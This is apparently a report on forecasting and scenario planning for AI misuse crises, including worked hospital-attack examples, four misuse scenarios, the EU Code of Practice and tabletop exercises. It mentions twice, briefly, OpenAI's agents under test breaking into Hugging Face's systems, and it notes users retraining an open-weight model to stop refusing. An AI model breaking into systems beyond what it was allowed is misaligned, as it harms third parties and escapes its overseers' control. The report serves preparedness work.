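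A government deciding whether to train incident specialists or build backup systems may have to look that far ahead. The event is also rarer than those in the tournament, which makes it hard to learn who forecasts it well. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of a shock at 2% and 15% a year. After a year without one, their Brier scores are 0.0008 and 0.045, both excellent. The chance of ten years without a shock is about 82% if the lower forecast is right and about 20% if the higher one is. Such a decade would therefore favour the lower forecast by only about four to one, and the government would have had to decide long before it ended.

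Forecasters can still help by answering questions about events that happen often enough to count. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the forecaster Chris Adams finds midrange forecasts of quantities more useful than yes-or-no questions about rare events. For the stolen model, he might rather estimate how many days software companies will take to fix serious flaws next year than whether a thief will use such a flaw to close a hospital. A government can check the estimate of repair times within months and use it immediately, because hospitals remain exposed until the flaws are fixed.

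### Acting out a conflict

Some of the best evidence for simulation comes from disputes whose outcome depends on how several parties respond to each other. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in eight conflicts. Some students role-played the parties to a dispute, and Green treated their decision as a forecast. Other students made predictions using only their judgement. The third set of predictions came from experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices.

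Of 105 role-play forecasts, 62% were right. The 23 game theorists got 31% of their 102 forecasts right, and the students using their own judgement got 32% of 357 right, so knowing game theory gave the experts no advantage.

Five of the eight conflicts came from Green's earlier research. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) reviewed the first study, which had six situations and more than 1,100 participants. Role-playing beat unaided judgement in all six, by widely varying amounts. It raised the share of correct forecasts from 5% to 75% in a dispute about a distribution plan, from 68% to 82% in one involving nurses, and from 5% to only 29% in a case called "artists' reprieve", where most of the role-players' forecasts were still wrong.

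Armstrong was not a neutral reviewer, because he had recommended role-playing for such conflicts himself and had told Green that the journal would publish the study if he answered reviewers' concerns reasonably. But the game theorists had some advantages, because they had volunteered and wanted their methods to do well, while many role-players were students in a class. Armstrong also asked people who believed in game theory to repeat the work. The game theorists did better than the role-players in the one situation that involved no interaction between groups.

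A plausible explanation for the overall result is that role-playing divides up a difficult task. A person predicting a negotiation alone has to imagine each side's offers and its reactions to the other. In a role-play, each person thinks only about their own side, and meets reactions they might not have imagined. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between an association of forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. People using unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would end in cancellation. The figure from the role-plays was 42%, and the parties did cancel the contract. Seeing both figures would have given the association more reason to prepare for losing its publisher.

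In all of Green's conflicts, though, the dispute already existed. The participants knew who the parties were and what was at stake, and they had to predict a decision. Nobody asked them whether or when the dispute would arise. The 62% figure therefore supports using role-play to predict whether a hosting firm would shut down a thief's servers if a frontier developer asked. It doesn't support using role-play to predict when the theft would happen, and it gives little support for predicting what an unidentified thief would do, because the organisers would have to invent the thief's aims.

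The result is also consistent with deLeon's warning against treating a political-military game's outcome as a prediction. RAND's games of the 1950s covered whole international crises, whereas Green's role-players faced a particular decision that could often have been predicted by guessing, and they were still wrong 38% of the time. A developer could run the same negotiation several times with different players and prepare for each response that comes up, even if it comes up only once.

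### The record on AI

Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been precise but badly wrong. Montgomery and Nelson recall that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the dangers of AI, once gave a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year. He later called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the numbers.

More recent forecasters have erred in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. According to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In another 2026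 publication, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, the institute said that recent results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to doubt the panel's later dates, though a model can pass tests faster than expected and still take a long time to master whole jobs.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, task length multiplies by six to eight each year.

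The two groups disagree about the pace of AI, but they are also forecasting different events, so the gap between their figures does not measure that disagreement. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Models might complete software tasks that take a person months while still doing worse than good lawyers or social workers. Someone could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's estimate for the next two years and still expect general intelligence much later than the project does.

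Neither forecast gives the date of a shock. A criminal attacking a hospital needs a model that can find flaws in the hospital's software, which doesn't require general intelligence. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the panel's median year for general intelligence was still more than two decades away. A ministry that was waiting for general intelligence before preparing would have been unprepared for such an attack, even if the panel's date turned out to be right.

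### Can planners do without probabilities?

Montgomery and Nelson wrote their critique when American agencies were commissioning fictional scenarios about AI and war. They also see problems with probabilities. Officials tend to round small ones down to zero. Before September 11, for example, the FBI and the aviation authority failed to act on warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. People also need a list of outcomes before they can assign probabilities, so they tend to concentrate on dangers they already know.

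Scenarios are meant to help with this, but they can mislead in other ways. People who have explored a scenario may think it more likely and read later events as signs of it. A frightening scenario can make them ignore probability altogether, and a few exotic ones can distract them from a larger number of ordinary dangers. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who pointed out that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Scenarios of this kind encourage governments to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, which makes an accidental launch more likely.

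A 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, about a smallpox attack, showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash over policy. Officials could use both findings without believing that a smallpox attack was coming. Montgomery and Nelson still recommend scenarios, but they advise using several, including commonplace ones, and having experts check them.

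They also recommend changing as little about the world as possible and keeping to existing capabilities. This advice is harder to follow for AI. In 2020, it would probably have ruled out a story in which AI agents under test break into another company's systems, because no model could do that yet. OpenAI's agents did it six years later. Writers of AI scenarios have to allow for capabilities that do not exist yet, but they can still keep everything else realistic, such as how quickly a ministry can hire people.

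Scenario planners' more basic reply is that nobody can sensibly put odds on some futures. Scoblic and Tetlock trace this view to the early nuclear age, when two countries could destroy each other within hours and there had been no similar war from which to calculate the odds. RAND's first attempt to model a nuclear strategy left out so much that it recommended sending ageing turboprop bombers without bombs to overwhelm Soviet air defences. Herman Kahn turned instead to scenarios, as "ersatz experience" of events that had never happened. Lempert and two RAND colleagues later rejected as unanswerable the question of what the future will bring, according to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006).

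No record of past thefts can produce a reliable probability for the theft of a frontier model, as the scenario planners rightly say. But planners who refuse to state a probability still act on a view of how likely the event is. In the break-even model, a government that pays $20 million a year for the crisis team acts as if the hazard were at least 1% a year. Montgomery and Nelson note that people without probability estimates may still treat some scenarios as more likely than others. If planners write down a range, their colleagues can at least dispute it.

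### Question clusters

Scoblic and Tetlock think scenario planners and forecasters can make up for each other's weaknesses. They cite a RAND report that ended with four scenarios for China in 2050, called triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Learning that China may rise, fall or do something in between doesn't much help an official choose a policy. A forecaster can estimate the chance that a skirmish in the South China Sea will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but can't say how much China will threaten American interests in the coming decades.

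The words "threaten" and "interests" are difficult for a forecaster because they have no exact meaning. A forecasting question has to pass what Scoblic and Tetlock call the clairvoyance test, that is, someone who could see the future must be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

They proposed writing a cluster of precise, short-term questions for each long-term scenario. For "triumphant China", they suggested asking whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba on 31 December 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America. If forecasts across the whole cluster moved in the same direction, American officials might want to reconsider their strategy, though no single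 answer would settle whether China was triumphing.

Intelligence agencies already watch for warning signs such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock see several advantages in their forecasting questions. Precise wording prevents analysts from deciding afterwards what counts as a large movement, and varied questions make any one misleading sign matter less. Forecasts can also change before anything happens. If good forecasters raise the chance of China taking the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can prepare while Taiwan still controls it.

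In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) replied to six commentaries on a reprint of the essay. Several commentators doubted that the two methods could work together under deep uncertainty. Their doubt applies most to the link between the questions and the scenarios. Forecasters can score well on China's growth in 2023, but somebody still has to judge how much that growth indicates about 2050, and nobody can score that judgement until then.

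### An AI misuse scenario in five steps

RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus have since set out a fuller procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. It brings together project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. Its five steps are to define the issue, break scenarios down into questions, organise the questions in a map, feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, and resolve the questions and start again. The following example, with all figures invented, applies these steps to criminals who use AI against hospitals.

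**Defining the issue.** A health ministry must decide in October 2027 whether to pay for offline backup systems in its hospitals. The ministry, hospital managers and the national cyber agency agree to look at attacks over the following three years. Fixing the decision date helps them choose useful questions, because an answer that arrives in 2029 will be too late.

The experts write three scenarios, which can then be broken down into questions. In the first, criminals use a freely downloadable model to find flaws in hospital software and attack dozens of hospitals at once. In the second, criminals still rely on stolen passwords and use AI mainly to write emails. In the third, suppliers use AI to fix flaws faster than criminals can find them.

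The experts then identify the drivers, the forces that would lead to the mass attack, and observable signals of each. They turn these signals into narrower questions that can pass the clairvoyance test. "Will criminals use AI against hospitals?" would fail because it is unclear whether a ransom note written by a chatbot would count.

| Driver | Signal | Question |
|---|---|---|
| What downloadable models can do | A model breaks into test networks without human help | By 30 June 2027, will the cyber agency publish results in which a freely downloadable model completes at least half the tasks in its network-attack test? |
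| Whether criminals use them | Investigators find evidence after an attack | By 30 June 2027, will the agency publish a report stating that attackers used an AI model to find the flaw through which they entered a hospital's network? |
| How exposed hospitals are | Hospitals install urgent fixes slowly | In the ministry's survey, how many days will the median hospital take to install urgent fixes issued from January to March 2027? |

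The method keeps questions based on their value of information, meaning how much the answers could improve the decision. Suppose the ministry gives the mass-attack scenario a 20% chance and would buy the backup systems if that rose to 30%. It estimates that the agency has a 40% chance of publishing a report of an AI-assisted break-in if the mass-attack scenario is unfolding, and a 5% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of a report is then 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 12%. If the report appears, the chance of the mass-attack scenario rises to 0.08 ÷ 0.12, or about 67%, and the ministry buys the systems. If no report appears, the chance of the scenario falls only to about 14%.

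The experts might also have asked whether criminals will hold any hospital's data to ransom by the same date. If they put the chance at 98% in the mass-attack scenario and 95% otherwise, a "yes" would raise the scenario's probability from 20% to about 20.5%. Forecasters could score very well on this question without helping the ministry decide.

The project managers organise the questions in a map, grouping them by driver and signal and putting the most useful ones first. The map also shows where two questions depend on the same evidence. For example, one new model might both pass the agency's test and turn up in a criminal investigation, in which case the ministry should not count the two answers as independent confirmation.

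**Planners can update scenarios with new forecasts.** In January 2027, the forecasters put the chance of the agency's report at 12%. By April, they have raised it to 25% because investigators have found a model on a suspect's computer. If this finding changes only the chance of the report, and not the chance of a mass attack with or without the report, the overall chance of a mass attack is now 0.25 × 67% + 0.75 × 14%, or about 27%. The ministry is close to buying the systems but would wait until the forecast for the report reached about 31%. Meanwhile, it could get prices from suppliers.

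At the end of June, the organisers record the answers, score the forecasters and brief the ministry in time for its October decision. If hospitals are installing fixes in four days when everyone expected thirty, the experts should reconsider how an attack could spread to dozens of hospitals. They then write new questions for the next budget.

The procedure makes the ministry's reasoning visible, but it does not make the 40% and the 5% more reliable. If the experts had put the chance of a report without a mass attack at 20% instead of 5%, the report would raise the scenario's probability to only 33%. The question also covers only what the agency publishes, so an attack it keeps secret would count as "no". Hospitals might respond to a worrying forecast by installing fixes sooner, which would change the outcome being forecast. A silent theft of model weights may produce no signal to ask about.

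In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) similarly want intelligence analysts to add forecasting to scenario planning and red-team analysis, not replace either. However, RAND has closed the programme that worked on integrated strategic forecasting. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive records 3,433 forecasters, about 200,000 forecasts and 409 questions, 298 of them scored. It ranks forecasters by accuracy, but a ministry considering the method would also want to know how often forecasts had changed decisions and whether those changes had helped.

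## Choosing and writing the scenarios

A crisis team can prepare properly for perhaps four or five scenarios out of millions. The health ministry's experts wrote three, all about attacks on hospitals. Each scenario combines particular values of the drivers, for example a freely downloadable model, a criminal gang and hospitals that install fixes slowly. Ten drivers with five possible values each give 9,765,625 combinations, according to notes by BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

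### From drivers to scenarios

An interior ministry testing its plans for AI misuse could begin by asking staff and outside experts which factors, or drivers, might change the course of a crisis. They would then judge how much each driver would affect the response and how uncertain it is. In *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire describe a well-known version of this process, called Intuitive Logics. The ministry's list might include these four drivers.

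| Driver | Effect on the response | Uncertainty | Use in the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer can cut off the attacker | Large | High | Varies |
| How soon responders learn of the danger | Large | High | Varies |
| How much hospitals depend on their computers | Large | Low | The same in all |
| The attacker's nationality | Small in the first days | High | Left out |

Planners already know how much hospitals depend on their computers, so they treat this dependence like one of Wack's predetermined elements and include it in every scenario.

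The two drivers that vary have two values each, which gives four combinations. Adding the three ways the attacker could have got the model (through the developer's service, by theft or by public download) gives twelve. Six of these are contradictory, because the developer can always close an account on its own service and can never cut off someone who runs a private copy.

The ministry keeps four of the six remaining scenarios, chosen because they would strain different parts of its response. It drops a theft that the company notices at once, because a theft noticed late tests the same people on a harder version of the same problem. It also drops a public release whose dangers stay hidden for months. This second choice is harder to defend, since testers may well take that long to find a dangerous ability.

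Checking for contradictions helps less when there are many drivers. With ten drivers of five values each, one impossible pair of values rules out 390,625 (5⁸) combinations, only 4% of the total. If each of the 45 pairs of drivers contained one such contradiction, placed at random, about 1.6 million combinations would remain on average.

### Reducing millions of combinations

In 2024, Convergence Analysis, a research institute that applies scenario planning to existential risks from AI, reviewed several ways to keep the number of scenarios manageable. The simplest is to vary one driver. The economist Antonin Korinek wrote three scenarios: artificial general intelligence arrives in about five years, it arrives in about twenty, or business continues as usual. Anthropic, a frontier developer, wrote three that differ in how difficult it is to make AI safe. Combining these two drivers gives nine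 scenarios. Convergence Analysis thinks people can usually reason directly about combinations of up to four to six drivers.

Hua and Belfield reached that limit when they studied whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI developed. Their drivers could combine in 486 ways, so they mostly assessed each driver separately. This saves work but hides how drivers interact. A ministry using the same shortcut might conclude that public releases and slow software repairs are each dangerous, but miss that a release does much more damage when repairs are slow.

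Computers can group the combinations instead. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and The Question*, listed 14 drivers with 47 values between them, which gave 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts to forecast each driver, then used general morphological analysis to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers, and wrote a narrative for each. Convergence Analysis objects that these scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can.

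A reader replied that this underrates the clusters. Experts might disagree about when a technology will arrive but agree about what would follow if it came early, and then a cluster could be more accurate than their forecasts. The post's author accepted this in principle but doubted that experts would agree on enough of these connections, because 14 drivers form 91 pairs. He also pointed to a large survey in which AI experts' answers changed with the wording of the questions.

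In another reply, a reader challenged the case for using scenarios. Convergence Analysis had cited a forecasting tournament on existential risks, in which experts and superforecasters still disagreed about AI after months of debate. The reader quoted a superforecaster who took part and had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The disagreement may therefore be due more to the choice of participants than to the limits of forecasting. But even with good probabilities, a ministry would not know what its staff would do in a crisis.

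Clarke and colleagues instead mapped how 26 drivers affect each other and the risk of catastrophe. Planners can represent a policy as a change to one driver and follow its effects through the map. Convergence Analysis considers this method fragile, because the map takes a lot of work to get right and a simple diagram is unlikely to capture complex, unprecedented events.

### Four scenarios for AI misuse

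The interior ministry's four scenarios might go as follows.

In the **biological threat** scenario, a man with some laboratory training has spent months getting help from an AI developer's model. Hospitals in two cities report an unusual infection, and police find his conversations with the model on his laptop three weeks later. The developer can close his account within a minute, but people are already ill. The scenario mainly tests whether doctors recognise the outbreak, whether laboratories can identify the disease, and how soon health officials and police share information.

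**A mass cyberattack.** A gang uses hundreds of accounts on an AI developer's service to attack thirty hospitals in one night. The developer can close the accounts if someone tells it what to look for. Hospitals have to treat patients without their computers, and the national cyber agency has to reach someone at the developer at three in the morning.

**Stolen model weights.** A developer discovers that someone copied its best model eleven days ago. Nobody has reported any harm. The company and the government have to decide whom to tell while they know very little, and a public warning might prompt the thief to act sooner.

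**An open-weight release with dangerous abilities.** A foreign company publishes the weights of a capable model. Within two days, users have retrained it to stop refusing requests and shown that it is good at finding software flaws and troubleshooting laboratory work. No one can stop the misuse by closing an account or catching a single culprit. The government has to protect likely targets faster than thousands of strangers can learn to attack them, possibly for months.

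The ministry can then list the capabilities each scenario calls for.

| Response capability | Biological threat | Mass cyberattack | Stolen weights | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing quickly what the model can do | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deciding who acts on incomplete evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warning hospitals and other likely victims | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
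| Fixing software flaws quickly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running hospitals without their computers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Closing attackers' accounts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Identifying and treating an unusual disease | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The three capabilities that all four scenarios need are good candidates for early spending, especially if they are cheap. But the number of scenarios that need a capability depends partly on which scenarios the ministry chose. If the ministry replaced the stolen model with a wave of fraud using cloned voices, software repairs would help in two scenarios instead of three. Doctors who can identify and treat an unusual disease are needed in only half the scenarios, but they might save more lives than everything else in the table.

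### How much detail to write

*Defining scenario* (2018) quotes the futurist Wendell Bell, who wrote that a scenario may be "full and rich or meager and lean". How much detail a scenario needs depends on its use. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that range from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. The centre chose them for plausibility and variety, so that policymakers could test long-term policies against them. Such scenarios can omit details that a crisis scenario must include, such as who answers the telephone on a particular night.

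A one-line scenario such as "A thief steals the weights and attacks hospitals" gives a crisis team almost nothing to work with. A fuller version might begin on a Friday in August, when a security engineer finds that someone copied the weights using the account of a colleague who is on holiday. The company's lawyer wants to confirm the theft before telling the government. On Saturday a journalist asks about a rumour. Each of these details forces a decision, such as whether the engineer may call the government without the lawyer's approval. The scenario doesn't need details like the thief's childhood, which might improve the story but wouldn't change what the company has to do.

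A detail is usually worth including if changing it would change what someone should do. Exact instructions for an attack rarely meet this test, and they could help an attacker if the document leaked. *AI Clarity*, Convergence Analysis' research agenda, also warns that detailed scenarios could reveal faster ways to build advanced AI. The institute planned to publish general insights and withhold specific technical details. Vivid detail can also inflate people's probability estimates, as it did in Tetlock's exercises.

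### Threat models and the EU's Code of Practice

Frontier developers usually write threat models, which describe a serious harm and the steps that could lead to it. For a biological threat, a developer would ask who might try to make a dangerous pathogen, which steps they would find difficult, and whether its AI model would help with those steps. It uses the answers to decide what to test and which safeguards to add. A government's scenario might begin where the threat model ends, with the first patients. Health officials need to know how many beds they have and who can order a quarantine. They may not know for the first few weeks that the attacker used AI.

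A published threat model can also be narrower than its writers' concerns. Convergence Analysis wrote in a post that Anthropic had designed its safety policy with only misuse and autonomous models in mind. An Anthropic employee, giving a personal view, replied that the company was also thinking about accidents and structural risks. The post's author answered that he had meant only the catastrophic risks listed in the policy. A government that borrows a developer's published list of risks should therefore ask what the developer left out.

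In Europe, developers can now use scenarios as part of showing that they comply with the law. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or prove in another way that they meet the AI Act, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, then defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

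The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires developers to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. These risks must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The scenarios must be "appropriate" in number and detail, but the chapter sets no minimum for either. Developers use the scenarios to work out how each harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity, then report the results to the EU's AI Office.

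The choice of scenario also affects how hard a developer has to test its model. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the relevant scenario, so they can stop much earlier if the scenario involves a lone amateur rather than a well-funded team of programmers. A developer can also do less testing for a model it considers about as safe as an earlier one, provided, among other conditions, that it foresees no materially different scenario. Both rules give developers some reason to write few scenarios with weak attackers, so the AI Office should examine the scenarios as closely as the test results.

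The interior ministry couldn't reuse these documents as they are. The Code defines a scenario as one in which a systemic risk might materialise, and a story that stops when hospital computers fail would fit that definition. The four required risks also don't include theft or public release, which the chapter treats as possible sources of risk. It separately requires developers to protect their weights. A developer could therefore write a scenario for every required risk without describing what anyone would do after a theft.

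### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

Britain's planning before Covid-19 shows the danger of choosing too few scenarios. The public inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett, concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. According to its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), risk assessments from 2005 onwards consistently named pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk. A 2018 briefing for a new health secretary put its likelihood at 3% a year, with 750,000 deaths in a "reasonable worst case". The assessments had only one other scenario for a human infectious disease, a new illness based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, and the 2014 and 2019 versions of that scenario assumed 200 deaths.

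On these figures, concentrating on influenza made sense. A 3% chance of 750,000 deaths averages 22,500 deaths a year, while a SARS-like outbreak every year would kill 200 a year. But the figures left out a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. Hallett disagreed with the witnesses who called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that a coronavirus pandemic was possible.

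Unlike the other two, the missing scenario would have given officials a reason to build a system that could test, trace and isolate people on a national scale. The influenza scenario did not take countermeasures into account, and planners treated widespread illness and death as inevitable, so they prepared to cope with the consequences. The SARS-like scenario assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The assessments also repeatedly stated that a national plan for SARS existed, but the government never produced one for the Inquiry, and Hallett was not satisfied that there had ever been one.

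Rehearsals did not correct the narrow choice of scenarios. Exercise Cygnus, a three-day exercise in 2016 about a deadly influenza outbreak, showed that Britain's preparedness and response could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic across the whole country. Peters reports in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* that the Inquiry also heard that the government kept the lessons secret from local councils. Even if officials had acted on every lesson, they would still have been preparing for influenza, because the exercise tested the response to the scenario they had already chosen.

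Asking more experts might not have helped either. Hallett notes that experts throughout the Western world regarded pandemic influenza as the greatest large-scale health emergency. A method like that of Kilian and colleagues, which looks for clusters in experts' forecasts, could easily have produced several versions of an influenza pandemic. Planners who use such a method should add at least one scenario that most of their experts consider wrong. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*, the Inquiry also wanted outside experts to challenge the government's plans, partly so that someone would ask "what if" questions.

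### Likely or severe?

British officials included a worst-case scenario only if it passed a threshold of likelihood. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised them not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, because it is often hard to assess with confidence. The academy wanted decisions to depend on how much damage an event would do and how well the country could deal with it. Hallett agreed, and added that governments should plan for unlikely events too.

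That advice works better for choosing scenarios than for spending money. Discussing an unlikely scenario may take a few officials a day, so even a small chance of finding a serious gap can justify it. But if the discussion ends with a proposal for a $400 million programme, the hazard rate matters in deciding whether to fund it.

A scenario that slightly exceeds what responders can handle can be more informative than the most severe one. If the interior ministry has 40 incident specialists and each attacked hospital needs four of them in the first week, its plan fails once criminals attack more than ten hospitals. A scenario with 300 hospitals would show only that the response collapses. With twelve, the ministry would have to decide which two hospitals go without help, or find eight more specialists. Hallett likewise recommends several scenarios for each risk, up to and beyond the reasonable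 worst case. A review after the 2009 swine flu pandemic had warned that people might mistake a single worst case for a prediction.

### Planning by capability as well

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. The British system was supposed to identify the capabilities the country needed and adapt them quickly in a crisis. She said that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

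Her argument for planning by capability is sound, because one capability can serve in many emergencies. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers can do so after a cyberattack, a flood or a failed software update. But planners still need varied scenarios to discover which capabilities belong on the list. Britain derived its list largely from influenza scenarios, so it gave too little attention to mass testing and tracing.

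The ministry can answer much of Hammond's objection about cost by not writing a separate plan for every scenario. It might set a target of warning 300 hospitals within an hour, whatever the cause, and use each scenario to look for reasons it would fail. The cyberattack may disable the hospitals' email, for example, while the theft may leave officials unsure whether they are allowed to share the developer's secrets. Each new scenario then takes an afternoon to discuss, plus whatever it costs to fix the problems it reveals.

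The scenarios should also continue beyond the first response, because the response can also cause harm. British planners had not properly assessed the side effects of restrictions on daily life, and lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020. In the cyberattack scenario, the developer might stop the gang by switching off the model for everyone. If hospitals outside the attack use the same model to write up patients' notes, the ministry has to find out beforehand how they would manage without it.

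## Running a tabletop exercise, and what those on AI have found

The interior ministry now has four scenarios, and it can run a tabletop exercise to find out what its officials would do in them. Many of the published exercises on AI use a format called "The Day After", which RAND devised for nuclear crises in the early 1990s.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

RAND developed the format in a project for the US Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *“The Day After...” Study*, describe giving teams scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a nonaligned country. The teams then had to work out a policy response.

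The blog post *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009) describes a game with three periods. Players first faced an unfolding crisis and chose a response. They then moved to the day after it struck and considered whether their measures had worked, though they probably had not. In the last period, they went back to before the crisis and asked what somebody could have done then to make a good response possible. Planners call this last step backcasting.

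RAND originally used the game to identify the schools of thought likely to dominate debate in Washington, running the same crisis many times with people from the policy community there. Everyone in a session discusses the crisis as one group, which suits that purpose. The organisers don't have to referee moves between opponents, and they can compare what different groups made of the same events.

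In 1995 RAND applied the format to what the Pentagon then called information warfare. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) reports on six runs between January and June, with senior national security officials and representatives of telecommunications and computer companies. The scenario was a conflict with Iran around the year 2000 over a threat to Saudi Arabia, in which computer networks in the United States were as exposed to attack as those near the fighting. Players found that the government might not know when an attack was under way, who was attacking or how. They widely agreed that the government needed to put one office close to the president in charge.

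Thirty years later RAND adapted the format for crises involving AI, in a series called Infinite Potential. Rich Girven, who works on the series, says RAND ran 52 sessions on nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that averages 13 or 14 players per session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes sessions in which 10 to 16 players play two turns, set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. At the start of each turn, an expert briefs the players and answers questions. The players then discuss what the events mean for the country, review options prepared by their fictional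 staff, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse. At the end the players reconsider their first response, and some groups also do the backcasting.

### Who should play

A ministry that copies this format has to decide how senior its players should be. Ministers and heads of agencies have the authority to act in a real crisis and can order changes to the plan right after the exercise. Their staff are more likely to know what the plan contains and whether the phone numbers in it still work. Staff may hesitate to contradict a minister in the same session, so the ministry might run a separate session for each group and compare the results.

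Officials who play their own jobs may discover that they don't know what powers they have. If they play someone else's, they don't have to defend their departments, but they have to guess what the real office-holder would do. In the 1960s Robert Levine criticised RAND's crisis games for their "ersatz people", because players differ from the people they represent. RAND now asks players to represent the interests and responsibilities of a post without imitating anyone who has held it, which makes the game easier to play.

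The ministry can also divide the players into opposing sides, as in a wargame. Thomas Schelling, who defended crisis games against Levine, thought this separation was essential. Two groups that cannot see each other's plans will misread signals and make threats that the other side doesn't understand. A single group cannot produce these misunderstandings, and they don't arise in a Day After game, which has no opposing sides.

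Several recent exercises have had such opponents. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes one on AI-assisted attacks with NATO and Ukrainian teams. The NATO teams won narrowly, defending critical infrastructure in two of three scenarios, but a German officer judged the Ukrainians more creative, more skilled with AI and faster. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of two US House committees played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The organisers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent can play in the same style against every group, though it may be weak at inventing attacks that China has never tried. In other games, such as Intelligence Rising, the players develop AI themselves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues,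 2024) describes Intelligence Rising after 43 games.

### Preparation, pressure and realism

RAND does not ask its players to prepare. This makes busy officials more likely to come, and they arrive without a position agreed with their department, but some of them will spend the first half hour learning what model weights are. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, dealt with this by presenting its research on AI risks to participants before starting its crisis simulation in April 2025. Molander and colleagues considered basic education a benefit of their exercises, because the subject was new and technical and policymakers seldom had the background for it. But if a ministry wants to test a plan, the players should read it beforehand, because they would be expected to know it in a real crisis.

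A two-hour exercise allows each of 16 players at most seven and a half minutes, or each of ten players twelve, before subtracting time for briefings. But the short format lets RAND repeat the exercise with many groups. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. A full day leaves time to work out who would pay for a measure or which law permits it, but fewer ministers can spare one.

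The length of an exercise also affects how much pressure organisers can apply. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, reviewed 14 papers on exercises in computing and cybersecurity, and noted that organisers deliberately overwhelm players with information to imitate the stress of an emergency. If the ministry gives its players forty messages in an hour, it can see whether anyone notices the one from the developer, but the players will have little time to think of a better way to protect the hospitals. A session meant to find new options should therefore have fewer messages than one meant to rehearse a familiar plan.

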